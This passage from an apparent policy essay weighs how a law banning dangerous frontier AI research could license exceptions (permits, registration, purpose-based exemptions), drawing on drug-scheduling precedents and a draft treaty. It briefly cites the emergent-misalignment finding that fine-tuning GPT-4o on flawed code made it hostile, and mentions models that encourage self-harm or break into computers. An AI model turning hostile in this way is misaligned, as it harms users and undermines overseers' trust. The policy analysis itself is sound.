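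Scher also expects a criminal ban to cut effort on frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its previous level because most people obey the law, though he calls this estimate speculative. In his 2025 talk, he described verification of the research ban as one of the plan's weak points. Verification would be harder still if AI systems did most of the research, because inspectors can't interview every copy of a model. Monitoring researchers this closely would also be dangerous. Scher warns that governments could use the tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate work.

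### Permits and exemptions for researchers

Some of that legitimate work involves making the models a ban targets, as in the research in case H and the studies of emergent misalignment. A law can allow this work by requiring a permit, by requiring only registration, or by exempting anyone with an acceptable purpose.

A permit gives officials the most control, since they examine the plan before work begins, but it also causes the most delay. In one drug study, a team at Imperial College London tested psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, on 12 people with depression. The team, whose leaders were campaigning for looser rules, reported that 32 months passed between winning the grant and giving the first patient a dose. Licences for a Schedule 1 drug caused only part of the delay, because the team also needed ethical approval and a manufacturer. A similar delay in AI would still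 leave a safety researcher studying models that nobody used any more.

The length of the delay depends heavily on what each permit covers. Suppose approval takes d days, and a project needs n training runs of t days each, with every run depending on the result of the one before. If each run needs its own permit, the project takes

$$n(d+t)$$

days, whereas with one permit for the whole project it takes d + nt. With 20 one-day runs and a 60-day wait, that is 1,220 days against 80. Permits for fine-tuning experiments should therefore cover a project and a range of behaviours, and leave the researcher free to choose the method and settings.

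Registration is faster because the researcher can start unless somebody objects. The HALT Fentanyl Act introduced a version of this for certain studies, mainly those with federal funding or approval for human trials. A scientist already registered for Schedule I or II research can begin such a study 30 days after notifying the government. The Act also lets a scientist with a Schedule I registration continue studying a substance that officials add to Schedule I during the project, provided he applies to cover it within 90 days. An AI law whose definitions can change at short notice needs the same rule, or a single emergency order could halt years of work. Scher proposes that high-risk organisations register their research plans, and suggests that automated screening could make the process much faster than the review of medical trials.

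Under a purpose-based exemption, a researcher can start work without waiting for approval, and has to explain the purpose only if the police investigate. This is easy for a university with lawyers and a written research plan. It is riskier for a student working alone, who can't be sure that a court will believe him. The developer in case A could claim the same purpose. The draft treaty lets its technical body authorise carve-outs for activities such as safety evaluations and medical technology, subject to the council's veto, rather than relying on stated purpose.

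Registration is probably the best choice for a chatbot that encourages self-harm. The researcher in H would describe his project, keep the weights where only named colleagues can reach them and record every copy. He would lose the protection if he published the model. Meeting these conditions would give visible evidence of his purpose, which a copy of the model file cannot provide, and most developers who want to release such a chatbot could not meet them. A model that can break into computer systems without help could justify a full permit, because one leak might do great damage. Models that produce child sexual abuse images need the narrowest exemption. In November 2025 the British government proposed letting ministers authorise particular AI developers and child-protection groups to test whether models can produce such images.

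None of these arrangements fits researchers who can't predict what they will make. Betley and colleagues did not expect training GPT-4o on flawed code to make it hostile, so they could not have sought permission beforehand to create a hostile model. A short period in which to report an unexpected result and secure the weights would protect such researchers. The treaty's channel for accidental discoveries could be a template, if it came with a promise not to prosecute people who use it promptly.
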